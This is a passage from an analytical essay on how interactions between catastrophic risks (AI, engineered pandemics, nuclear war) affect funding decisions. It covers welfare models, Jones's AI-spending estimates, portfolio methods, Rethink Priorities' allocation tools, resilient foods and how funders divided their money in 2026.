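A second halving would leave people poorer. They would have less to lose, which by itself lowers the value of protection, but each unit they lost would matter more. When risk aversion is above 1, the greater value of each unit outweighs the smaller loss, so willingness to pay rises. Extinction would leave nobody to benefit from the protection, so willingness to pay falls.

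The value of preventing one catastrophe therefore depends on whether the other would leave survivors. An AI catastrophe that wrecked the economy would increase the value of having prevented a pandemic, while one that killed everyone would reduce it. A funder assessing how AI risk affects the case for biosecurity has to judge which kind of AI catastrophe is more likely.

In the model, projects against dangers that people survive are substitutes, so a planner who tests them one at a time can approve too many. The same planner can approve too few projects against separate extinction risks, because those projects are complements.

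Health economists have studied the same effect for individuals. *Health investment complementarities under competing risks* (Dow, Philipson and colleagues) starts from the fact that a person "cannot die twice", so reducing one cause of death makes it more worthwhile to reduce the others. *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks* (Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin, 1999) concludes that judging a programme such as measles vaccination only by its effect on measles may seriously underestimate its value.

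According to *Background Risks and the Value of a Statistical Life* (Eeckhoudt and Hammitt, 2001), a large background risk of death can substantially lower what someone would pay to reduce another risk of death, but a small one has a negligible effect. That agrees with the 10% row in the table, where willingness to pay falls by only about one percentage point.

### Counting deaths

The 2015 model treats deaths as lost consumption. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2020) models the two separately. In the later model, a pandemic kills a share of the population but doesn't change what the survivors consume.

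The value of a statistical life, which is based on what people pay for small reductions in their chance of dying, can be used to compare deaths with lost consumption. Estimates average about seven times a person's lifetime consumption. With risk aversion of 2, a death then counts as much as an 88% fall in that person's consumption. By this measure, a pandemic that killed 5% of people would be as bad as a 26% fall in consumption for everyone.

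They estimate willingness to pay to end two dangers, pandemics and severe economic contractions, assuming risk aversion of 3. In the milder case, a pandemic happens every 50 years on average and kills about 4% of people. Society would give up about 10% of its consumption to end that danger. In the more severe case, pandemics are twice as frequent, and society would give up 18%. Between 35% and 40% of this willingness to pay exists only because economic contractions are also a danger.

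Eeckhoudt and Hammitt found that financial risk makes people less willing to pay for their own safety, which seems to contradict this. The results probably differ because they studied how much money an individual would pay, and someone who might become poorer has more reason to keep their money. Martin and Pindyck instead treat a death as a fixed percentage loss of consumption, which does more harm when people are poor. So even for dangers that leave survivors, the direction of the effect can depend on how a model values lives.

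Including deaths also breaks the rule that benefits add and costs multiply. The two dangers still interact, but the planner has to calculate welfare separately for averting neither, each one alone, and both.

The estimates depend heavily on the value of a statistical life. If a life is valued at seven times lifetime consumption, the lives of everyone in the United States are worth about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times the present value of the country's output over the next 40 years. With a multiple of two or three, willingness to pay to end pandemics falls to 4–9% of consumption. That is still far more than governments spend, and several studies suggest that governments could greatly reduce the danger for much less.

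The later model doesn't extend to extinction. If its formula were applied to a disaster that killed everyone, the calculated loss would be no greater than if everyone survived with an eighth of their consumption. The formula gives some value to the consumption of the dead because their wealth passes to other people, but after extinction nobody would be left to inherit it.

### How much to spend on AI risk

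Charles Jones considers the cost of reducing extinction risk from AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person. That is more than annual output per person, about $85,000.

How much society should spend also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's central case, there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone at the end of a ten-year period. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Counting only the welfare of people alive today, Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

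| Change from the central case | Best yearly spending (share of GDP) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Future people equal in number to the current population also count | 29.5% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different combinations of assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. In 33%, the best policy was to spend nothing, because the risk was too low or the spending too ineffective. Even in the central case, it would be best to spend nothing if spending were only a fifth as effective.

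The conclusion that spending could be worthwhile is convincing, since it needs only a modest risk and an ordinary value of life. Shulman and Thornley similarly conclude that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on catastrophes, without relying on the value of future generations. The exact percentages are much less convincing, because Jones chose the range for how well spending works without data. The 8.1% figure is the average of the budgets that would be best if the government knew which simulation resembles reality, so it isn't necessarily the right budget for a government that doesn't know.

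In this model, other existential risks lower the chance that people will be alive to enjoy the future. At Ord's average rates, engineered pandemics and nuclear war would lower that chance by about 0.3% over the decade, which hardly changes the optimal level of spending. A 50% chance of extinction from other risks would have the same effect as halving the value of life, which cuts optimal spending from 15.8% of GDP to 8.3%.

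### Do these results apply to AI safety?

AI safety budgets are far below these levels. The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) converts 1% of US GDP into about $290 billion a year and estimates that AI safety is underfunded by a factor of more than a thousand. The post is pseudonymous and was written with AI help, so it is weak evidence. But even if actual spending were ten times what the post implies, it would still be a tiny share of the economy.

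A project that takes only a small share of GDP hardly affects whether society can afford another. Jones's model uses risk aversion of 2, so spending a share s of GDP makes each remaining dollar 1 ÷ (1 − s)² times as valuable. The measures Shulman and Thornley recommend would cost up to $40 billion a year, or about 0.14% of US GDP, so any other project would need only about 0.3% more benefit per dollar to be worthwhile. If the government instead spent 15.8% of GDP on AI risk, a pandemic programme in the same decade would need about 41% more benefit per dollar.

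The strange results also fade when the costs and benefits are small. In a working-paper version of *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2014) note that society should avert all three catastrophes in their example if all the costs and benefits are small enough, and dividing them by ten is sufficient.

However, the hurdle for a second project depends on the benefit of the first, so a low cost is not enough on its own. Suppose a cheap programme removes a danger that society would give up 40% of its consumption to avoid. With risk aversion of 2, the next project's benefit must be at least 1.67 times its cost, however little the first programme cost. That would rule out a project that barely passes the usual test, but not one that cost 0.1% of consumption and was worth 5%, since its ratio would be above 50. If the best AI and biosecurity projects are as cost-effective as their supporters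 believe, they would clear any plausible hurdle.

The case for leaving worthwhile projects undone is even weaker when the catastrophe is extinction. Preventing a catastrophe that would leave people poorer raises the hurdle for the next project, but preventing extinction lowers it. The only remaining reason not to do more is that projects use up society's resources, and current safety budgets use very little of them.

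Some AI policies could still be large enough to matter because their main cost is lost consumption, which doesn't appear in any budget. Suppose AI would raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year, the higher rate in Jones's earlier work, and a government delays it by one year. Consumption would then be about 7% lower in every later year than without the delay. This is equivalent to a permanent 7% tax, which is higher than any cost in the table of seven catastrophes. A government considering such a delay should therefore evaluate it together with any other very costly protection, instead of testing each one separately.

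## How should a budget handle interactions?

Funders often choose between causes by ranking them on importance, tractability and neglectedness. The three multiply together to give the value of the next dollar:

benefit per dollar = importance × tractability × neglectedness

Importance is the benefit of solving 1% of the problem, tractability is the percentage of the problem solved by a 1% increase in resources, and neglectedness is the percentage by which an extra dollar increases those resources. Each cause gets its own three figures, so the rule has no obvious place for a project that reduces two risks, or for a risk whose size depends on work in another field.

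An old comment on the EA Forum applied a simple version of the rule. The commenter, who worked in biosecurity, noted that 18% of people engaged in effective altruism worked on AI alignment and 4% on biosecurity, a ratio of 4.5 to 1. But Ord estimated existential risk at 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, a ratio of only 3 to 1. The commenter concluded, with moderate confidence, that more people should move into biosecurity.

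The workforce figures are now history, but we can still ask whether interactions would have changed the conclusion. Matching people to risk makes sense if every doubling of a field's workforce removes the same share of the risk it works on. The table adjusts the risks for two possible overlaps, using invented sizes for both:

| Overlap | Risk that AI work addresses | Risk that biosecurity addresses | Ratio |
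| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10% | 3.3% | 3.0 |
| Biosecurity also helps with a tenth of AI risk | 10% | 4.3% | 2.3 |
| AI work also helps with half of pandemic risk | 11.7% | 3.3% | 3.5 |
| Both | 11.7% | 4.3% | 2.7 |

All four ratios are below 4.5, so the advice still holds. Even if AI work helped with every engineered pandemic, the ratio would be only 4. Different risk estimates could easily reverse the advice, though. The middle of Cotra's ranges, 25% for AI and 2% for biology, gives a ratio of 12.5. In this case, the choice of risk estimates mattered much more than the interaction.

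### Why a ranked list can waste money

Interactions cause more trouble when a funder ranks individual projects and funds them from the top down until the money runs out. *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) shows that this procedure fails to maximise the benefit when the projects' uncertain effects are correlated, as they often are. Cox finds this flaw in scoring systems for terrorism, environmental hazards and computer security, among others.

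Suppose, with invented numbers, that one kind of attack has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that any of three projects would eliminate that risk if it worked. Two are filters for AI models, each with a 50% chance of working. They use the same method, so either both work or neither does. The third is air disinfection, which has a 45% chance of working, independently of the filters.

| Projects funded | Chance that at least one works | Risk removed |
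| --- | --- | --- |
| Both filters | 50% | 1 point |
| One filter and air disinfection | 72.5% | 1.45 points |

A funder who could afford two projects and followed the ranking would buy both filters, and the second would add nothing.

The correlation matters so much here because both filters protect against the same danger. If they protected against different dangers, they would prevent the same expected number of catastrophes whether or not they failed together. A funder would then care about the correlation only if it were risk-averse, for example because it wanted to be fairly sure of achieving something.

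Cox's alternative is portfolio optimisation, which means choosing the set of projects with the greatest joint benefit. Twenty projects allow more than a million combinations, too many for anyone to estimate the effect of each. But most projects don't interact much. If the 20 fall into five groups of four, with interactions only inside each group, a funder needs estimates for just 80 combinations and can then add up the effects across groups. An analyst should probably do this arithmetic before showing anyone the options, because people combined separate risks badly in the experiments by Elga and colleagues.

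Portfolio methods also need probabilities, and these may not exist for deliberate attacks. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, point out that attackers often know things that defenders don't, and argue that defenders can't produce valid probabilities for actions based on that knowledge. This is a serious objection to precise optimisation against terrorists or hostile states, and perhaps against a hostile AI. It is weaker against the filter example, because a funder can know that two filters share a method without knowing how likely an attack is.

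### Rethink Priorities' models

The research organisation Rethink Priorities has built two public tools for comparing charitable portfolios. The earlier one, the Portfolio Builder (2024), divides a budget between global health, animal welfare and existential risk. Users set how quickly returns diminish in each area, how likely projects are to fail or do harm, and how averse they are to risk. With no risk aversion, the tool usually allocates most or all of the money to existential risk. In one example, adding a little risk aversion shifts the whole budget to the other two areas.

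This shows how attitudes to risk affect a budget, but it doesn't help much with interactions. The tool assumes that the areas are independent and that no other funder responds. It also treats existential risk as a single item. Users can enter three projects of their own instead, but Rethink Priorities advises caution if the projects belong to the same area, since their outcomes probably aren't independent.

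The second tool, released in 2026, guides a fund that gives to other funds across the same three areas. Rethink Priorities argues that donors shouldn't divide their money among causes before looking for the best projects within each, because a good project can lose out when its category looks weak. By its count, only 2% of the effective altruism movement's work on priorities in 2025 compared projects across causes.

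According to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, the model allocates an assumed budget of $200 million, $2 million at a time. Each $2 million goes to whichever funds look best at that point under a weighted mixture of moral views and ways of combining them. In the model, each additional dollar a fund receives achieves less than the one before.

The model allows for AI's effect on other causes in two ways. A user can multiply a fund's cost-effectiveness by a number above 1 if AI will make its work more valuable, or below 1 if AI will make it less valuable. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund our first distribution round* adds that the model also discounts every fund that doesn't work on AI under moral views that include a substantial chance of AI catastrophe soon. This discount is the survival adjustment described earlier.

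Both adjustments appear to stay fixed while the model builds the portfolio. This hardly matters for the discount, because if the budget lowered AI risk from 10% to 9.9%, the value of other work would rise by only about a tenth of a percent. It could matter a lot for projects that address the same danger. In the first example of an AI safeguard and a biological defence, funding the safeguard halved the value of the defence, but this model lowers a fund's score only when that fund itself receives money.

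Allocating money in steps also makes it hard to find complements. Suppose one fund paid only for outbreak detection, which is worth nothing without a response. The model would allocate nothing to that fund at every step, even if another fund in the portfolio later paid for the response.

Rethink Priorities acknowledges that it struggles to model interactions, such as a grant that attracts or drives away other funders, or a badly run policy campaign that damages similar ones, a problem it considers most relevant to AI. It also warns that small changes in how total extinction risk is divided between AI, biology and nuclear war can shift large parts of the budget. The fund distributed a little over $700,000 in its first round, far too little for its grants to interact much. The omission would be more serious if someone used the model to plan the full $200 million.

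### Resilient foods and AI safety

Another approach is to estimate each project's effect on every risk it touches, then add up the results, counting each benefit only once. Resilient foods, such as mushrooms, suit this approach because people could produce them without much sunlight after several kinds of disaster.

In *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) compared work on resilient foods with work on AI safety. They used Monte Carlo models, which repeatedly draw random values for the uncertain inputs and record the range of results. With inputs taken partly from a survey of catastrophic risk researchers, they were about 98% confident that the next dollar would do more good if spent on resilient foods than on AI safety, and about 84% confident for the hundred-millionth dollar spent on the foods.

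Those percentages are easy to misread, because an option that is probably better can still be worse on average. Suppose a dollar for resilient foods is certain to do 1 unit of good, while a dollar for AI safety has an 84% chance of doing half a unit and a 16% chance of doing 20. Resilient foods are then better with 84% confidence, but AI safety does about 3.6 units of good on average. A funder therefore needs to know the expected benefits as well as the confidence.

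*Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, a companion study by Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, covers disasters that destroy industry or electricity supplies, such as a solar storm. They were only 50% to 88% confident that spending about $40 million on preparations would be more cost-effective than AI safety. To make AI safety better than the first spending on preparations, they had to set four inputs to pessimistic values at once in one model and seven in the other. They still thought AI safety was more important and should receive more money in total. These views are consistent because the next dollar can do the most good in a small field even when a larger problem deserves most of the budget.

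Both comparisons come partly from ALLFED, which works on resilient foods, so other researchers should check the inputs. The comparisons are also out of date, because spending on AI safety has grown greatly since 2022. That growth has probably lowered the value of the next dollar spent on AI safety, while faster AI progress may have raised it.

Interactions between risks could raise or lower the value of a safety measure. Food reserves, for example, would be worth more if they made it easier for a government to shut down infrastructure that a rogue AI was using. But they could do harm if they made a country harder to deter from nuclear war. A reader of the EA Forum post *Should we be spending no less on alternate foods* raised this concern, and the reply was that the threat of losing half its population would still deter such a country.

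That seems plausible, and we can calculate how wrong it would have to be for resilient foods to do no good overall. Ord's estimates imply that about 2% of full-scale nuclear wars would be existential catastrophes. If resilient foods halved that to 1%, the chance of war would have to double, from 5% to 10%, to cancel the benefit. Someone who counted all the harm from war, not only the existential risk, might be more worried. If the foods prevented a fifth of that harm, a rise from 5% to 6.25% would cancel the benefit.

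Estimating effects on every risk is the most complete method, but it requires the most information, and an advocate can easily list the helpful effects and forget the harmful ones. The deterrence question is a good model for how to check for harmful effects. A funder can identify a possible harmful link, then work out how large it would have to be to matter.

### Projects that are useful either way

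A funder who can't estimate a link between risks could choose projects that would be worthwhile whether or not the link exists. FAS similarly recommends that governments look for policies that perform well across many possible futures for AI. Its suggestions include testing AI systems in realistic conditions, speeding up defensive uses and preparing to recover from failures.

Such projects aren't always the best choice. Consider two equally expensive ones, again with invented benefits:

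| Project | Benefit if AI greatly raises biological risk | Benefit if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI safeguard | 10 | 0 |
| Outbreak detection | 4 | 3 |

Detection is useful whether or not AI greatly raises biological risk. But if there is a 50% chance that it does, the safeguard has an average benefit of 5 and detection only 3.5. Detection is better on average only if that chance is below one in three. A funder who is fairly sure the chance is higher should buy the safeguard, although it may turn out to be useless. Detection makes more sense for a funder who has no idea whether the chance is above or below one in three, or who would find it hard to justify spending everything on a project that achieved nothing.

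### Paying for both halves

Complements such as detection and response can each look like a poor investment alone, so a funder can evaluate them as one project and pay for both. If it can't afford both, it could offer to pay for detection on condition that someone else pays for the response.

In October 2026, the British government committed £100 million to a new laboratory for AI and biosecurity. OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits and model access instead of cash (Stan, 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*). The two contributions are probably complements, because model access would achieve little without scientists and equipment, and the scientists could do less without the most capable models.

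Joint projects are valuable because each part makes the others more useful, but this dependence also makes them fragile. If two partners each independently have an 80% chance of delivering their part, there is only a 64% chance that both will. The British laboratory could lose much of its value if the companies changed their terms of access. A funder should therefore lower its estimate of a joint project's value to account for the risk that a partner drops out, and prefer combinations in which each part would do some good alone.

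### Paying to learn about the link

Researching whether two risks are linked before choosing a project can do more good than funding either project immediately, if the answer would change the choice. In the safeguard and detection example, a funder who had to choose now would buy the safeguard, for an average benefit of 5. With research that established whether AI greatly raises biological risk, the funder would buy the safeguard if so and detection if not, raising the average benefit to 6.5. The funder could spend up to 23% of its budget on this research and still do better than by choosing now, assuming each project's benefit is proportional to spending.

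Research is worth much less when the funder is already nearly certain, because it would rarely change the funder's choice. If there were a 95% chance that AI greatly raised biological risk, research would be worth at most 1.6% of the budget.

These are upper limits, since real studies leave some doubt. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and still couldn't rule out a useful benefit for beginners. UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* describes a newer grant for a University of Virginia project on one of the main uncertainties the trial left, which is how well AI benchmark scores track what people can do in a real laboratory. The answer could affect spending on both AI safeguards and biological defences.

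FAS suggests asking people who propose a policy what evidence would change their minds, and whether they expect it in time to act. It also recommends that governments track a few indicators of AI progress and decide in advance how to respond to changes in each. A funder could likewise agree now to move money into air disinfection if a new trial finds that AI helps trained biologists much more than beginners. Without such a plan, the funder might not change its spending even if the research arrived in time.

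### The case for ignoring interactions

All these methods take time, and the result may be no better than a simple ranking. Pannell Discussions' *Ranking environmental projects 7* (2013) recommends that rankings leave out correlations between the risks that could cause an environmental project to fail. For example, local opposition might also make it harder to get money for maintenance. In theory a ranking should include such correlations, but according to the post, different kinds of risk are probably only weakly correlated, the data are poor, and the formula would become complicated and confusing.

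A rough calculation supports the advice. Suppose a project faces two possible causes of failure, each with a 20% chance. Its chance of success is 64% if they are independent and 80% if they always occur together. Even this extreme correlation makes the project only 25% more valuable, while estimates for different catastrophic risks often differ by a factor of five or more.

Poor estimates can also make a budget worse. Suppose interactions typically raise or lower a project's value by 10%, but estimates of them are typically wrong by 30 percentage points. A funder who ignored interactions would typically misjudge a project's value by about 10%, and one who trusted the estimates would misjudge it by about 30%. The best use of such estimates would be to shrink each one to a tenth of its size, but that would reduce the typical error only to 9.5%, which would hardly justify the work of making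 them.

If interactions were larger, typically changing a project's value by 50%, ignoring them would produce errors of about 50%, and using even the same poor estimates would be better. Whether to account for interactions therefore depends on how large they are likely to be compared with the error in estimating them.

Specialisation is another reason to keep the fields apart. A grantmaker who knows virology will choose better biosecurity projects than a generalist, and the difference could easily exceed the effect of a 10% interaction. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* favours specialised grantmakers for catastrophic risks because the field changes quickly and its results are hard to measure.

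Finally, people can nearly always invent a link that favours the project they already like. A nuclear expert can argue that war would make AI harder to govern, an AI researcher can argue that aligned AI would prevent pandemics, and a biologist can argue that respirators protect against hostile AI. These links are plausible, but nobody has measured them. In the earlier example, assuming that nuclear war would raise AI risk made the indirect benefit of preventing war five times as large as the direct one. An analyst who can choose such assumptions freely could justify almost any order of priorities.

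This problem can arise without bad faith, because people know most about the links that involve their own field. A reader of Rethink Priorities' launch post raised a similar concern about its model, which came from a team with more experience in animal welfare than in global health. One safeguard is to require the same analysis for every project, including its harmful links and its competitors' helpful links.

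### When each side is right

Small donors can ignore how their own grants interact, because a $50,000 grant to one project barely changes the value of any other. But they still have to consider what everyone else is doing. Paying for outbreak detection, for example, is a poor use of $50,000 if no government could respond to an outbreak.

There is a strong case for ignoring interactions when projects address separate dangers. If the dangers are independent and as likely as Ord estimates, having to survive all of them changes the relative value of AI and pandemic work by less than a tenth. A much larger common cause could make the adjustment important, but then it would probably be better to look for projects that address that cause.

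Ignoring interactions is a mistake when two projects protect against the same danger or one depends on the other. In Righetti's model of bioterrorism, a fully effective AI safeguard eliminated most of the value of a public-health programme. No plausible error in the estimate would make an interaction of that size negligible. Interactions also matter for policies so expensive that they make the economy noticeably poorer, since these raise the benefit that other protection must offer to be worth funding.

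A funder can often tell which case applies without estimating the interaction. If one project removes three times as much risk per dollar as another, an interaction would have to eliminate more than two-thirds of the better project's value to change their order. An interaction that large is unlikely between a treaty on warheads and a filter on an AI model, but quite possible between two filters that use the same method.

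This suggests that specialists can evaluate projects in their own fields, while someone with a view of the whole budget can check the few pairs that could change a decision.

### How funders divide the money in 2026

The largest relevant grantmaker is Coefficient Giving, which until late 2025 was called Open Philanthropy. It has separate programmes for AI and biosecurity, under the same leader. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives these totals:

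| Year | AI safety | Biosecurity | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million | 5.6 |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million | 5.4 |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | Over $150 million so far | About 6.7 |

The 2026 ratio compares a full-year forecast with only part of the year's biosecurity grants, so the final ratio may be lower. For scale, Berger (2026) reports in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that Coefficient Giving's 2025 total was over $1 billion across all causes.

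The ratios fall between the 3 that Ord's estimates imply and the 12.5 from the middle of Cotra's, but that doesn't mean anyone set the budget by comparing risks. Coefficient Giving says it will keep expanding as long as it finds opportunities worth backing, and that staff time is the main limit. If so, the main drawback of studying interactions is that staff have less time to investigate grants. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator, which speeds up decisions but gives people from other programmes fewer chances to notice an overlap.

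When Coefficient Giving invited biosecurity proposals in 2026, its reasons included the risk that people would use AI to develop biological weapons and the risk that AI systems would themselves use biotechnology to cause harm. Cotra thought her comparison had left out the benefit of reducing the second risk. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals, Biosecurity* covers clean air and protective equipment as well as safeguards on AI and biotechnology. Its *Navigating Transformative AI* lists misuse among the dangers the AI programme addresses, so a project on AI and bioweapons could reasonably apply to either programme.

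The accounts still put each grant under one heading. In the grant list in Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*, a $2.32 million grant to Global Shield for advocacy on global catastrophic risks appears under AI. Using a single heading prevents double counting, but it also makes it hard to tell from each field's total how much work covers several risks.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit linked to the AI company, instead groups biosecurity with AI model safety and the effects of AI on children in a programme called AI Resilience. Taylor, in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, says the biosecurity work will cover natural outbreaks as well as those that AI makes possible. This is sensible because a good detection system works for both. The foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion across all its programmes over the following year, but Taylor gives no separate figure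 for biosecurity. Nuclear risk isn't among AI Resilience's initial priorities.

Other funders are becoming more specialised. In August 2026, EA Funds replaced its Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund. For now, the new fund will support biosecurity and nuclear work only where it involves AI, because its managers see fewer opportunities outside AI and have limited expertise there. Longview Philanthropy is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, which gave more than $3.5 million for work on AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. Longview says that running a public fund across several causes takes sustained attention, and that it is better at advising major donors. It still has a separate fund for nuclear weapons policy.

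These closures left Giving What We Can, which recommends charities and funds to donors, without either of the funds it had relied on for catastrophic risks. It approached eight possible replacements and found only Longview's nuclear fund ready for evaluation, according to its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026). Even if that fund does well, Giving What We Can doesn't expect to give it all the available money, because nuclear policy is only one way to reduce catastrophic risk.

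Nuclear work already receives little from some funders that cover several risks. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) examines about $34 million in grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Around 86% went to AI, 7% to biosecurity and less than 1% to other catastrophic risks, including nuclear war. The analysis assigns each of 89 organisations to one or two causes, then estimates the least and most each cause could have received. AI's range is $28.2 million to $30.6 million, so overlap between causes makes little difference to its total.

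A fund that restricts its nuclear grants to work involving AI might reject a project that would be useful with or without AI, or encourage the applicant to exaggerate the project's connection to AI. A specialised nuclear fund avoids both problems if it has enough money.

Some funders support the connections between fields directly. The Hewlett Foundation, which paid for the study of benchmarks and laboratory skill, has a $100 million initiative on emerging technology and security. It describes innovation and safety as "natural complements", though not in the economic sense (Hewlett Foundation, 2026). OpenAI has also given the Nuclear Threat Initiative a grant for an international system to share information about biological threats from AI (Scientific American, *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used to make bioweapons*).

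### Government risk assessments

Governments have a stronger reason than most charities to consider interactions, because they can pay for very large projects and are responsible for every risk. But their public assessments mostly examine risks one at a time. RAND's 2024 assessment for the US government covers six hazards: AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroids and comets. It notes that AI could make other dangers worse but doesn't provide the joint probabilities that a model of compound risk would need.

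The UK's National Risk Register describes a reasonable worst case for each risk and plots it on a grid by likelihood and impact. A scenario can include knock-on effects, such as a cyberattack that disrupts hospitals. But the grid can't show that one risk becomes more likely after another, or that two would do more harm together.

Grids can mislead even when the risks are independent. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* warns that rankings based on categories can hide large differences and sometimes reverse the correct order. Suppose a grid calls any probability above 10% "high" and any disaster with more than a million deaths "severe". It would rank a threat with an 11% chance of killing 1.1 million people above one with a 9% chance of killing 10 million, even though the second has more than seven times as many expected deaths.

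Better categories wouldn't be enough to guide a budget, because these documents assess hazards, while the most important interactions are often between projects. A minister couldn't use them to tell whether a stockpile of respirators is worth less once AI companies have effective safeguards. FAS notes that many institutions are organised around particular sectors, although the risks from AI cut across them. The respirators would probably belong to a health department and the safeguards to a technology department. Unless someone compares the two proposals before either is approved, each department could make a sound case for a project that the other department's project makes much less valuable.
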